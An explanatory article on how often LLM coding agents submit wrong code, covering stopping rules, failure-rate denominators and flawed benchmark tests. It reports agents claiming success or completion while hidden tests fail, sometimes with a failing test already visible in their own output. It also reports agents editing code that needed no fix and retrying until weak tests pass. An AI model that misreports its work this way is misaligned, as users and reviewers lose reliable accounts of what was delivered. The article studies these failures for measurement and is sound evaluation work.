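# When LLM coding agents submit wrong code: how often it happens and why simple stopping rules miss it

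## The work loop, the decision to submit, and how wrong submissions are counted

A coding agent is a large language model with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. It works on a programming task step by step, then submits its code. Usually the agent itself, or a rule in the software around it (the *scaffold*), decides when to submit, without human involvement. The decision is based on partial evidence, such as some tests passing, a reviewing model raising no objection, or the last few revisions changing nothing, and the submitted code is sometimes wrong.

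VentureBeat's *Claude Code's /goals separates the agent that works* opens with the example of a code-migration agent that finishes its run with the pipeline looking green. Several pieces never compiled, and nobody finds out for days. The measured rate of such failures depends a good deal on what counts as a wrong submission and what total the count is divided by.

### From task to submission

An agent fixing a bug in a software repository starts by reading the bug report, searching the source files and perhaps reproducing the fault. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) recorded agents with budgets of 100 to 250 steps, where a step is one model call plus the action it requests. The median step at which they first edited source code ranged from 9 to 45, depending on the model and the benchmark.

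After that edit, the agent has a *candidate*, which is the program or patch it holds at a given moment. (A patch is the difference between the original repository and its current state.) The agent then checks the candidate, for example by running tests that came with the task or that it finds in the repository, writing a small script of its own, or asking another model for a review. If the check fails, the output goes back into the model's context and the model writes a new candidate.

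Revision can make a candidate patch better or worse. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) describe this with two probabilities in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*. The *fix probability* is the chance that one more revision turns a wrong candidate right, and the *break probability* is the chance that it turns a right one wrong. If the current candidate is right with probability b, the next one is right with probability b × (1 − break) + (1 − b) × fix. More revision therefore doesn't guarantee a better patch, and an agent that already has a correct one gains nothing by changing what it does and may break it.

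The loop ends with a *submission*, also called a *release*, when the agent ends the run and hands over the current candidate as finished. A *stopping rule* determines, from what the agent has observed, whether to submit now or keep working. One example is "submit as soon as the supplied tests pass". The agent's own judgement that it is done is also a stopping rule, though an unwritten one. Some set-ups also let the agent stop without fully committing to its candidate. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), the agent can escalate to a human, or declare the task complete while flagging the result as unverified.

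### What the agent observes and what only the scorer knows

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an agent's position when it submits. After command k, the agent has a patch π(k) and a history h(k), which consists of the task, its own replies and all command outputs so far. The patch's correctness, Q(π), is 1 if the benchmark's scoring tests pass and 0 otherwise. A usable stopping rule can depend only on h(k), which never includes Q, so any such rule has to estimate Q from the history.

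Three sorts of tests figure in this, and confusing them causes much of the trouble.

*Supplied tests*, also called public or visible tests, come with the task. *Self-tests* are checks the agent chooses to run while working, whether it wrote them or picked them from the repository. *Hidden tests* are the benchmark's scoring tests, which the agent never sees. SWE-bench, the main repository benchmark, has two groups of hidden tests. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the faulty code and must pass after the repair, while PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass and must still pass afterward. In benchmark results, "correct" means only that the code passes the hidden tests, which can themselves be faulty or incomplete.

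Studies differ in how they detect self-tests. Yang and colleagues count a command as a self-test only if it runs the repository's test suite through a recognised test runner while the patch is non-empty, and they note that this misses custom scripts. Passing self-tests also vary in how much evidence they provide. Suppose the agent edits a date parser and then runs forty existing tests, all of which already passed on the buggy version. If all forty pass again, the edit did no damage that those tests can detect, but the results don't show whether it fixed the bug. Showing that requires a *bug-discriminating test*, which fails on the original faulty code and passes on the repaired code.

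### Short functions and repository repairs

The evidence on wrong submissions comes from two kinds of benchmark.

In the first kind, the agent writes a short program. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are collections of small Python exercises with enlarged test suites, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of problems from programming contests. An MBPP+ task has a one-paragraph prompt, the name of the function to write, a reference solution and a set of input-output pairs. There are enough tests that researchers can show some to the agent and withhold the rest. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) took 100 tests per MBPP+ task, used 30 as the visible check and reserved 70 for scoring.

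In the second kind, the agent must fix a problem in a real code base. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from Python repositories, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that take longer. The agent gets an issue description and the repository, and must find the relevant code before it can change anything.

Repository tasks are larger than short-function tasks, but the difference in available tests matters more for stopping. Papamarkou and colleagues point out that SWE-bench has no public tests separate from the scoring tests, so they had to leave their public-test check undefined there. An agent on a short-function task can stop when the supplied tests pass, but an agent repairing a repository has to choose or write its own tests, so the quality of its evidence depends on the same model that wrote the patch.

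### When a wrong submission is premature

A *premature incorrect release* occurs when an agent submits a wrong candidate while it still has budget for further work. The budget may be a limit on steps, tokens, time or money. The term comes from Cho and Sun, who use it for the errors their more cautious release rule is meant to reduce.

Their experiment shows why the definition needs subdividing. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote ten candidates in sequence for each task, whether or not any rule would have stopped sooner. The later candidates show what further work would have produced after the point of submission.

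Task Mbpp/598 is to check whether an integer is an Armstrong number (153 is one, since 1³ + 5³ + 3³ = 153). The first candidate passed 26 of the 30 visible tests and was wrong. A rule that releases a candidate once the model's token-by-token uncertainty drops below a threshold released this one immediately. The candidates from the second step on were correct. This is an *avoidable wrong release*, which is a premature incorrect release in a run that would have ended with a correct candidate if it had continued.

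The task in Mbpp/74 is to check whether a list of words follows a given pattern. All ten candidates passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, and all ten were wrong. The same uncertainty rule submitted the first of them. That submission was also premature, since nine steps remained, but only declining to submit would have prevented the error.

In other runs, the agent has a wrong candidate when the budget runs out. If the system submits it, the submission is wrong but not premature, and studies count these runs differently. Cho and Sun's system abstains at the step limit. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, also counts runs that exhaust their steps separately from submitted patches. Yang and colleagues score whatever patch is in the working tree at the end of the run. These differences can affect reported failure rates, so they are worth checking before comparing papers.

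Cho and Sun's published rates allow a rough count of the two premature cases for the uncertainty rule. On their 178 held-out tasks, it made 139 releases, 37 of them wrong. In 23 of those 37, no correct candidate appeared in any of the ten steps, so waiting longer could have prevented at most 14 of the wrong releases. These figures come from one weak model on short exercises, so the proportions should not be applied to current agents. The distinction still applies, because the two cases call for different remedies.

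"Would have ended with a correct candidate" also requires the last candidate within the budget to be correct, not just an earlier one. On a third task, Mbpp/643, the first candidate was right, the next three were wrong, and correctness then flipped back and forth until the last two candidates were right. A rule that released the wrong second candidate committed an avoidable error if the budget was ten steps, but not if it was eight, because the eighth candidate was also wrong. Cho and Sun use a looser test, classing a task as feasible if a correct candidate appears anywhere in the sequence. The two tests would also give different results on repository tasks. Cim and colleagues found that in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, later edits broke it and the run ended unsolved.

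All of this depends on knowing what would have happened next. For a rule imposed from outside, the recorded run already includes the later steps. Yang and colleagues replay finished runs, score each intermediate patch with the hidden tests, and determine what a given rule would have submitted. A rule that only cuts a run short cannot affect the steps before the cut, so the comparison is exact as long as the replay reproduces the intermediate states. If the agent itself chose to stop, there are no later steps to check, and finding out what would have happened requires making the agent continue. This gives only one sampled continuation out of many possible ones.

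### One count, three denominators

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and its first candidate is right on 600 of them. It submits whenever the supplied tests pass. The tests pass 95% of right candidates and 30% of wrong ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| First candidate | Tests pass, agent submits | Tests fail, no submission yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong | 120 | 280 | 400 |
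| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) names the four inner cells correct completion (570), false rejection (30), false acceptance (120) and safe non-release (280). In a real loop, the agent would revise the 310 held-back candidates and test them again, which gives the wrong ones more chances to pass.

The run's 120 wrong submissions can be reported as three valid rates. The rate *per task* is 12%, which is useful to whoever assigns the work because it measures how often a task ends in a wrong submission. The *wrong share of releases* is the percentage of submissions that are wrong, here 17.4%, and it matters most to whoever receives the finished code. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong candidates that a check or rule accepts. Here it is 30%, and it measures how well the tests filter out wrong code.

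The false acceptance rate is the easiest of these to mistake for another. To get from it to the wrong share of releases one needs to know how often the agent is right in the first place. If a fraction p of candidates is right, and the check passes a fraction s of right ones and f of wrong ones, then

wrong share of releases = (1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Across the models and benchmarks that Papamarkou and colleagues tested, the probability p that a first candidate was right ranged from 0.05 to 0.96. If the invented tests stay the same, then by the formula 1.3% of submissions are wrong at p = 0.96 and 85.7% at p = 0.05.

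Chen and colleagues observed a milder version of this. They had models repair programs that an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite had broken, assembling each repair from a menu of code fragments. A check on typical inputs accepted on average 41% of all the wrong repairs that the menu allowed. With that check and one revision permitted after a failure, Qwen3-8B released 98 wrong repairs in 456 attempts (27% of its releases) and GPT-5.6-luna released 22 (5% of its releases). The stronger model mostly did not propose wrong repairs in the first place.

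Even the false acceptance rate is not a fixed property of the tests, because it depends on which wrong candidates they are given. When Chen and colleagues let models write whole programs instead, the typical-input check accepted 52% of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs and 71% of GPT-5.6-luna's, counting only programs that ran without error. The 71% figure is uncertain because GPT-5.6-luna made few such mistakes, but it suggests that a stronger model's rarer errors can be harder to catch.

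Published error rates use different denominators. Yang and colleagues report that hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which a self-test passed. Because the denominator is runs with a passing self-test, this is a similar measure to the share of releases that are wrong. It does not measure the fraction of wrong patches that pass a self-test. Cho and Sun calculate their "false-release rate" over the tasks on which the system never produced a correct candidate. This rate is 77% for the uncertainty rule, although the rule's 37 wrong releases are 27% of its releases and 21% of tasks.

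The choice can change how two agents compare. Mehta ran several models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and resolved 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted in 70% of runs and resolved 50%. From these rounded rates one can work out the rest:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in a submission | 100% | 70% |
| Wrong submissions, share of all runs | 56% | 20% |
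| Wrong submissions, share of submissions | 56% | 29% |
| Wrong submissions, share of unresolved runs | 100% | 40% |

The last row is only a proxy for the false acceptance rate, since some of Gemini's unresolved runs may never have produced a candidate to accept. The two models' resolve rates differ by only six points, but GPT-5 delivered nearly three times as many wrong patches because Gemini often ended a failed run without submitting anything and GPT-5 never did.

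## How often coding agents submit wrong code

Mehta's figures come from 50 tasks, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have successors. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) covers models in use in autumn 2026. It graded 55,545 requests and found that 8.6% of the requests ended in a wrong submission. The rate ranged from 4.2% to 12.7% across models.

### Ten models on chains of requests

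These figures come from BOBA-Bench, which has an agent build on its own earlier patches. Most benchmarks instead give an agent one task on code that people wrote, grade the patch once and discard it. BOBA-Bench has 280 *chains*, each consisting of 20 requests taken from the commit history of one of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent reads a specification for the first request, changes the code and submits it. Each later request arrives in a fresh conversation, with the repository exactly as the agent left it. After each submission, a grader in a separate container runs the hidden tests for that request and for the earlier ones. The agent is never told the results or that it is working on a chain.

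The requests are based on real changes in which the developers edited source code and tests together. The new tests must fail before the developers' change and pass after it. Language models, mostly Claude Opus versions, wrote the specifications from those tests without seeing the developers' code. Three models from different families then had to agree that each specification contained enough information to satisfy the tests.

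A wrong submission is a *silent miss* if it fails the hidden tests of its own request, and a *regression* if it breaks a test that passed before. Of the 4,787 wrong submissions, 3,634 were silent misses, including 250 that were also regressions. The other 1,153 were regressions that passed every test of the new request.

One regression occurred in cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked GPT-5.6 to add three decorators, which are markers placed above a function. Each had to register a command even when used alone, and GPT-5.6's code did this correctly. Request 9 asked that the decorators also work when stacked on one function. Working in a new conversation, the agent searched the commit history for older behaviour to preserve. It saw that the decorators had been added only in the latest commit and concluded that there was none. It then rewrote two of them, and they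 no longer registered a command when used alone. The agent submitted after the 41 application tests it could see passed. The hidden test for request 9 passed too, but two tests from request 8 now failed and were still failing when the chain ended.

The first three columns of the table come from each model's first attempt at the 280 chains. The last column is the average over eight attempts.

| Model | Wrong submissions, share of all requests | Same, where all earlier work was intact | Same, where something was already broken | Chains fully correct at the end |
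|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.6% | 4.3% | 11.9% | 61.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.4% | 6.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.4% | 6.9% | 13.8% | 51.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.8% | 7.1% | 14.9% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6% | 6.7% | 15.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 9.2% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10.1% | 8.1% | 16.7% | 45.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.1% | 8.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
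| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.7% | 9.6% | 20.7% | 39.2% |

Cuadron and Gupta separately publish a "request completion" rate of 66–84%. A request also counts as incomplete if a test that broke earlier in the chain is still failing, so subtracting this rate from 100% does not give the rate of wrong submissions. Opus 5.5 completed 84.0% of its requests, which leaves 16.0% incomplete, but only 4.2% of its requests introduced a new failure.

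Nearly all of the 4,787 were premature incorrect releases. The agents had unlimited model calls and two hours of tool time per chain, and only 11 of the 2,800 first attempts ran out of tool time or context. A separate experiment gives a rough idea of how many were avoidable. Cuadron and Gupta took misses by five models, told the agents only that outside verification had failed, and gave them one more round of work. The agents repaired 29–45% of the misses, depending on the model, so they were able to write correct code for those tasks. But the message gave them information they had lacked, and longer runs alone might not have fixed the same share.

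The overall rate of 8.6% is far below the 56% in Mehta's runs of GPT-5. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differ. A BOBA specification has a median of 493 words and names the functions that the hidden tests call, whereas the median SWE-bench Verified issue has 143 words. Many BOBA projects are also tiny, with a median of 424 lines of code where the first chain starts. But BOBA's changes are larger, with a median of 73 changed lines against 7 for SWE-bench Verified. Neither rate is much use for estimating the rate in another setting without knowing how clearly the tasks there are specified.

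### How a small rate adds up

A user who delegates a chain of requests cares about the whole chain. If an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance h of failing at each new request, it completes a chain of 20 without any failure with probability (1 − h)^20. For Opus 5.5, h is about 2.8%, so the formula predicts that 57% of chains have no failures, and Cuadron and Gupta measured 55.7% on the first attempt. For Opus 4.8, h is about 6%, which predicts 29%, and the measured share was 27.5%. The fit is close for all ten models, so agents do not seem to get much worse at avoiding a first mistake as the project grows.

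Agents sometimes fix an earlier failure while working on a later request, so the share of chains that end fully correct is 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the share that never had a failure. But of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% ever passed again.

In the table, wrong submissions are also far more common on repositories that were already broken, 15.8% overall against 6.6% on intact ones. This comparison overstates the damage, because chains that break early tend to contain harder requests. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' own code. Kimi K3 then failed 5.6% of them, against 25.0% when it had to build on its own undetected miss. The figures were 13.5% and 28.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 13.1% and 21.8% for Fable 5, though Fable 5's difference is small enough to be chance.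 So a wrong submission also causes some of the failures that come after it, and a benchmark that grades each task from a clean start cannot measure this effect.

### Claims of success and admitted failures

Someone who receives a wrong patch is better off if the agent's final message says that two tests still fail than if it says that everything works. Rates of wrong submission alone do not distinguish these cases.

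Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 silent misses and 300 accepted submissions, with 60 of each from each of five models. They used fixed text-matching rules to determine whether the agent's last test run had passed and whether one of its final messages claimed success without a hedge. Both were true of 61% of the misses and 50% of the accepted submissions. The sample came from earlier runs in which one conversation continued through the chain and stopped at the first failure.

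| Last test run passed and agent claimed success | Silent misses | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 62% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 40% | 32% |
| All five | 61% | 50% |

A passing last run followed by a confident message was therefore, if anything, slightly more common when the code was wrong. If 8.6% of all submissions are wrong, the pooled shares in the table imply that about 10% of those with a passing last run and a success claim are wrong. This estimate combines two sets of runs with different models, so only its direction is reliable. The text-matching rules are also imperfect. When Cuadron and Gupta implemented them a second time, independently, the 61% became 56%.

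Without the condition on tests, 79% of the misses included a claim of success. GPT-5.6 often ends without any closing statement, and it claimed success in only 40% of its misses and 35% of its accepted submissions. Some of the remaining misses therefore made no claim either way, and admissions of failure must account for less than a fifth of the sample. In at least 43 of the 300 misses, one of the tests that caused the rejection had already appeared by name in the agent's own output before it submitted, and was still failing when it last appeared there.

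A larger count includes nearly all submissions by the ten models, but it covers only test runs, not claims. The agents ran some test before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the wrong submissions followed a passing local run. Submissions that followed a passing run were wrong 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% overall. Yang and colleagues found a rate of about 30% on nearly the same measure, with harder-to-read tasks and other models, so the rate varies a great deal between settings.

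An experiment with a *rules file* shows how an honest report can accompany wrong code. A rules file is a page of instructions that a team keeps in its repository for coding agents to read. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents three-step tasks in up to 20 small web applications. The agents worked with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of similar length, or no file. Hidden tests, written before the runs, scored each of the 504 steps.

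In 440 of these steps, the agent claimed that tests pass. The claims were mostly true of the tests the agents were referring to. Dhuri found no case where an agent made the claim while the repository's original tests failed, and the two agents whose commands the study could parse always ran tests before their final message. But in at least 12 of the 440 steps, fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. In 11 of those 12, the agent also declared the task complete, so at least 11 of the 209 declarations of completion were over-claims of this kind.

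All 11 came from one agent, Codex CLI running gpt-6.1-sol, in four repositories, and only when the rules file was present. One rule in the file required an idempotency key for any handler that a client might call twice. The caller supplies this key so that the server can recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a card twice. Another rule was to implement exactly what the task asks. Codex CLI followed the first rule and made its endpoints reject requests without the key, which the hidden tests never send. The agent's own tests passed, and presumably they included the key. Codex CLI's final hidden-test score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

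The agent's reading is defensible, as Dhuri says, and a different author might have written hidden tests that accept it. Each condition ran only once, and an error in a chain's first step carried into the next two, so the 11 over-claims amount to about four independent mistakes. But the threshold makes the count of over-claims too low, because it excludes submissions that fail one hidden test in nine, which are wrong by the usual standard.

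The over-claiming rate also depends on the denominator, because an agent that rarely declares completion will rarely over-claim, even if its code is wrong. Codex CLI declared completion in 74 of its 108 steps, and Claude Code in 18 of 180.

Coding agents sometimes report their failures openly. In a side experiment of Dhuri's that tempted agents to install an invented software package, one Claude Code run ended with a message that the two requested functions were not implemented and that a person needed to decide. In Mehta's runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended some failed runs without a submission, which has a similar effect for the recipient. A failure rate that counts only unsolved tasks would not distinguish either outcome from a wrong submission that passes for a right one.

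### When the right patch is no patch

Cavalcanti and colleagues found in 2013 that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports. An agent that works through a queue of reports will therefore encounter bugs that somebody has already fixed, and the correct submission for those bugs is an empty one.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built FixedBench to measure how often agents change code that has already been fixed. They took 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, applied the developers' fix in advance, and gave the agent the original bug report. Any change to executable code counted as a failure, but edits to tests, comments and documentation did not. Five models edited code needlessly in 35–65% of cases, even with the full commit history and a working test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 35% and GPT-5.4 mini in 39.5%. Both are older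 or smaller than the models in the BOBA table.

The agents' recorded steps suggest two causes of the needless edits. Often the agent never tried to reproduce the bug before patching it. In other runs it confirmed that the bug was gone but changed the code anyway. The wording of the instructions had a large effect on GPT-5.4 mini. It made needless edits in 63.5% of cases when told to edit the code base, 52.5% when told to reproduce the bug first, and 11.5% when also told that it could leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix. More reasoning effort hardly reduced needless edits.

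The same prompt, with its added permission to abstain, did harm on half-fixed bugs. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty patch from a weaker model, so the bug report was still valid. Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases under the plain prompt and 81.3% with permission to abstain, while the share it solved fell from 8.7% to 6.0%. GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 77.3% of cases under the plain prompt and 93.6% with permission to abstain. An unchanged repository is a wrong submission here, and it is easy to overlook because there is no diff to review.

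The rate of wrong submissions depends on whether needless edits count as errors. Many of these edits may be harmless, in which case hidden tests would score the submission as correct. Counting them as errors therefore gives a higher rate than hidden tests do.

### Wrong patches that pass the hidden tests

All the rates so far, except those for FixedBench's already-fixed tasks, count a patch as correct if it passes the hidden tests. SWE-bench's tests come from the pull requests that fixed the original bugs. Developers wrote them to check their own fixes and had no reason to anticipate every other patch someone might try.

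Incomplete tests also let wrong programs pass on HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks of short functions. EvalPlus (2023) exposed such programs by adding tests. UTBoost (2025) did the same for SWE-bench, using a language model to write the extra tests. It found 345 wrong patches that had gone undetected, but it could strengthen the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks by looking more directly for gaps in them. The method first finds the lines of code that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and a model writes tests for those that no existing test reaches. A model then writes deliberately faulty variants of the developers' patch that still pass, and more tests to reject them. Three models vote on whether each variant is faulty or equivalent to the patch. If a test rejects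 a variant they judge equivalent, another step loosens the test.

The top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. Across all 15,000 attempts (30 agents with 500 tasks each), this raises the failure rate from 26.4% to 41.0%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests had lowered the same agent's score by only one point, so the size of the correction depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

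The rate also depends on what counts as wrong. Yu and colleagues give the example of a change to Django, a web framework, that passes a database password to another program through an environment variable. Such variables must be strings. The developers' fix converts the password to a string, but 25 agent patches do not, so they fail if the password is configured as a number. The original tests used only string passwords. This is a real defect, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, and a reviewer might well have accepted the patches. Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may also be right, because models wrote the new tests and judged which variants were equivalent. The 19.8% is best read as the share of passing patches that fail much stricter tests.

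SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests seem no better. Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen about the same proportion of test suites in a sample of 150 Pro tasks as in Verified.

A scorer can also miss errors by running too few tests. In BOBA, 24% of the wrong submissions passed every test for the requested feature and failed only older tests. A grader that checked only the requested feature would have reported a wrong-submission rate of 6.5% instead of 8.6%.

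A project's maintainers may reject working code because it is hard to read or lacks tests of its own. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed agents' patches by hand and found that passing the tests did not always mean a patch was fit to merge. If "wrong" means "not fit to merge", hidden tests again make the measured rate too low.

### Right patches that fail them

Benchmark tests can also reject correct code, which makes agents look worse than they are. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that focused on 138 tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta point out that 16% is a minimum, because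 OpenAI chose the tasks for their high failure rate rather than at random. They also cite a later OpenAI analysis that found defects in roughly 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

A typical flaw of this kind is a test that requires something not stated in the task, such as a particular function name or error message. An agent cannot infer such a requirement from the issue or discover it by working longer, so it has no reason to continue. Counting these failures as premature releases therefore inflates the premature-release rate in particular.

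BOBA has the same problem to a lesser degree, despite its checks. A model judge assigned a cause to each of the 4,787 failures, and a second judge reran the doubtful ones in the original environment. The judges attributed 795 failures to the tests. Excluding those lowers the rate of wrong submissions from 8.6% to 7.2%. These attributions are uncertain because two model judges chose the same cause only 55% of the time on an earlier set of failures, and no person has checked the labels. Most of the failures were avoidable in principle, since another model or attempt had satisfied the same request in 4,614 of the 4,787 cases.

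Even when the tests judge every patch correctly, the measured rate may also be lower than it would be on new work because the model saw the solutions in training. Given the first 40% of a developer's change, three Claude models reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14–19% of BOBA samples. Cuadron and Gupta found no sign that the models completed more chains in the projects they had memorised, but that comparison is uncertain by 12 to 18 points either way.

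### The two errors together

Let m be the measured share of submissions that fail the hidden tests. If a fraction r of the failing ones is actually right, and a fraction a of the passing ones is actually wrong, then

true wrong share = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)a.

The leading agent in Yu and colleagues' study passed 394 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and failed 106. Stricter tests rejected 83 of the 394 passing solutions. OpenAI's audit found about 82 tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, so at most about 82 of the 106 failures could be correct solutions. If all 106 failures were real and the stricter tests were right about all 83, the agent failed 189 tasks, or 38%. If 82 of the failures were correct solutions and the stricter tests were wrong about all 83, it failed 24, or 5%. Both extremes are unlikely, but they mean the published failure rate of 21% could be as much as 17 percentage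 points too low or 16 too high.

For agents that rarely fail, a in the formula matters more than r, because far more of their submissions pass than fail. In BOBA, the 795 failures attributed to the tests lower the rate of wrong submissions by 1.4 percentage points, but this would be canceled out if only 1.6% of the accepted submissions were wrong. If BOBA's hidden tests were as lenient as Yu and colleagues found SWE-bench Verified's to be, about 25% of submissions would actually be wrong. Nobody has yet examined BOBA's tests in the same way.

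## Stopping when the supplied tests pass

Short-function tasks often come with example tests. The simplest stopping rule submits the first candidate that passes all of them:

1. Write a candidate.
2. Run the supplied tests on it.
3. If every test passes, submit the candidate.
4. If a test fails and budget remains, revise the candidate and return to step 2.
5. If the budget runs out, end the run, either without a submission or with the last candidate.

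CodeSIM, a 2025 system in which several language-model agents plan, write and debug a program, stops when the supplied tests pass, according to Silva and Perera's *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026). Papamarkou and colleagues use this stopping rule as a baseline for their Bayesian controller. A run that follows the rule can still submit wrong code, because some wrong programs pass the tests.

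### How much a pass raises the odds

As before, p is the chance that a candidate is right, and s and f are the shares of right and wrong candidates that pass. A candidate is right and passes with probability ps, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Dividing the first by the second gives Bayes' rule in odds form:

odds that a passing candidate is right = p/(1 − p) × s/f.

In the invented example of 1,000 tasks, 600 first candidates were right, and 95% of right candidates and 30% of wrong ones passed the tests. Before the tests, the odds that a candidate was right were 600 to 400, or 1.5. A pass multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, which gives 4.75. This matches the earlier table, where 570 submissions were right and 120 (17.4%) were wrong.

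Since s cannot exceed 1, a pass can multiply the odds that a candidate is right by at most 1/f. For tests that accept 30% of wrong candidates, that limit is a factor of 3.3. If these tests accepted every right candidate, the wrong share of releases would fall only from 17.4% to 16.7%. Halving the false acceptance rate instead would lower it to 9.5%.

If only one candidate in five is correct, the odds that a candidate is correct are 0.25. Passing the supplied tests raises those odds to 0.79, so a passing candidate is still more likely to be wrong than right.

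### What happens on later attempts

The first round leaves 310 of the 1,000 tasks without a submission. If each retry on these tasks is right with probability 0.2, about 56% of the later submissions are wrong, by the calculation above.

| Round | Tasks tested | Right releases | Wrong releases | Wrong share of all releases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 1,000 | 570 | 120 | 17.4% |
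| Retry 1 | 310 | 59 | 74 | 23.6% |
| Retry 2 | 177 | 34 | 42 | 26.3% |
| Retry 3 | 101 | 19 | 24 | 27.7% |
| All later retries | 57 | 25 | 32 | 29.3% |

An agent that retries until its code passes the supplied tests ends with about 707 right and 293 wrong submissions (the rows are rounded). The retries add 137 of the right submissions and 173 of the wrong ones. If the harm from a wrong submission is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one, leaving these 310 tasks unsolved would have been better.

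This calculation assumes that every retry has the same 0.2 chance of being correct regardless of earlier attempts, that the tests are as good at catching later mistakes as earlier ones, and that the budget never runs out. Real retries usually follow feedback. Feedback can make a correct revision more likely, but it can also lead the model to patch only the failing example, which would raise the false acceptance rate.

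Differences in task difficulty are enough to produce the drop from 0.6 to 0.2. Suppose the model solves about 654 of the tasks 92% of the time and never solves the other 346. It still gets 600 right on the first attempt. But 242 of the 310 tasks left after the first round are impossible for it, so the next retry is right only 20% of the time, although the model has not changed. If the loop continues until everything passes, all 346 impossible tasks end in a wrong release. The totals are then about 636 right and 364 wrong, which is worse than in the table.

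Each retry also gives a wrong candidate another chance to pass. On a task that the model cannot solve, one attempt produces a wrong release 30% of the time, and five independent attempts produce one 83% of the time. Retries increase the share of releases that are wrong because the hardest tasks get the most retries. If all tasks were equally hard, the share would stay the same, because right candidates would get the same extra chances.

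Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single task. With A = ps and B = (1 − p)f, the probability that up to N independent attempts end in a right submission is

A/(A + B) × (1 − (1 − A − B)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate approaches A/(A + B) and never exceeds it. More attempts raise the chance that some candidate passes without making the passing candidate more likely to be correct.

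Iyengar also reports that difficulty can vary widely across mathematics problems. On average, 27% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts are correct. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer on 96% of the problems. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used HumanEval's original tests to decide when to stop and the larger HumanEval+ suite to judge correctness. Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. With a penalty for wrong submissions, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For a weak model, it could be zero if the penalty for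 a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one. The models are old, and a subset of tasks with poor tests accounts for much of the effect.

Rerunning the tests can cause a similar problem even if the code stays the same. A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code. If a flaky test passes a faulty program one time in ten, an agent that runs it up to three times gets a pass 27% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a pipeline which reruns its checks until they pass, without recording the attempts, accumulates code that passed by luck. Under the paper's rule, a rerun counts only when the record shows that the code and the test were unchanged and the environment was different.

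### Tests that miss the changed behaviour

How often wrong code passes depends heavily on the test inputs. Chen and colleagues measured this for repairs after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite. Many of their 73 tasks involve a silent change, where the old program still runs but gives a different result. For example, an enumeration member may print as 3 instead of Priority.HIGH.

The model receives the requirement, the relevant release notes, the old program and a typical input. The check runs the proposed repair and compares its output with the requirement. Hidden inputs then test whether a released repair is correct.

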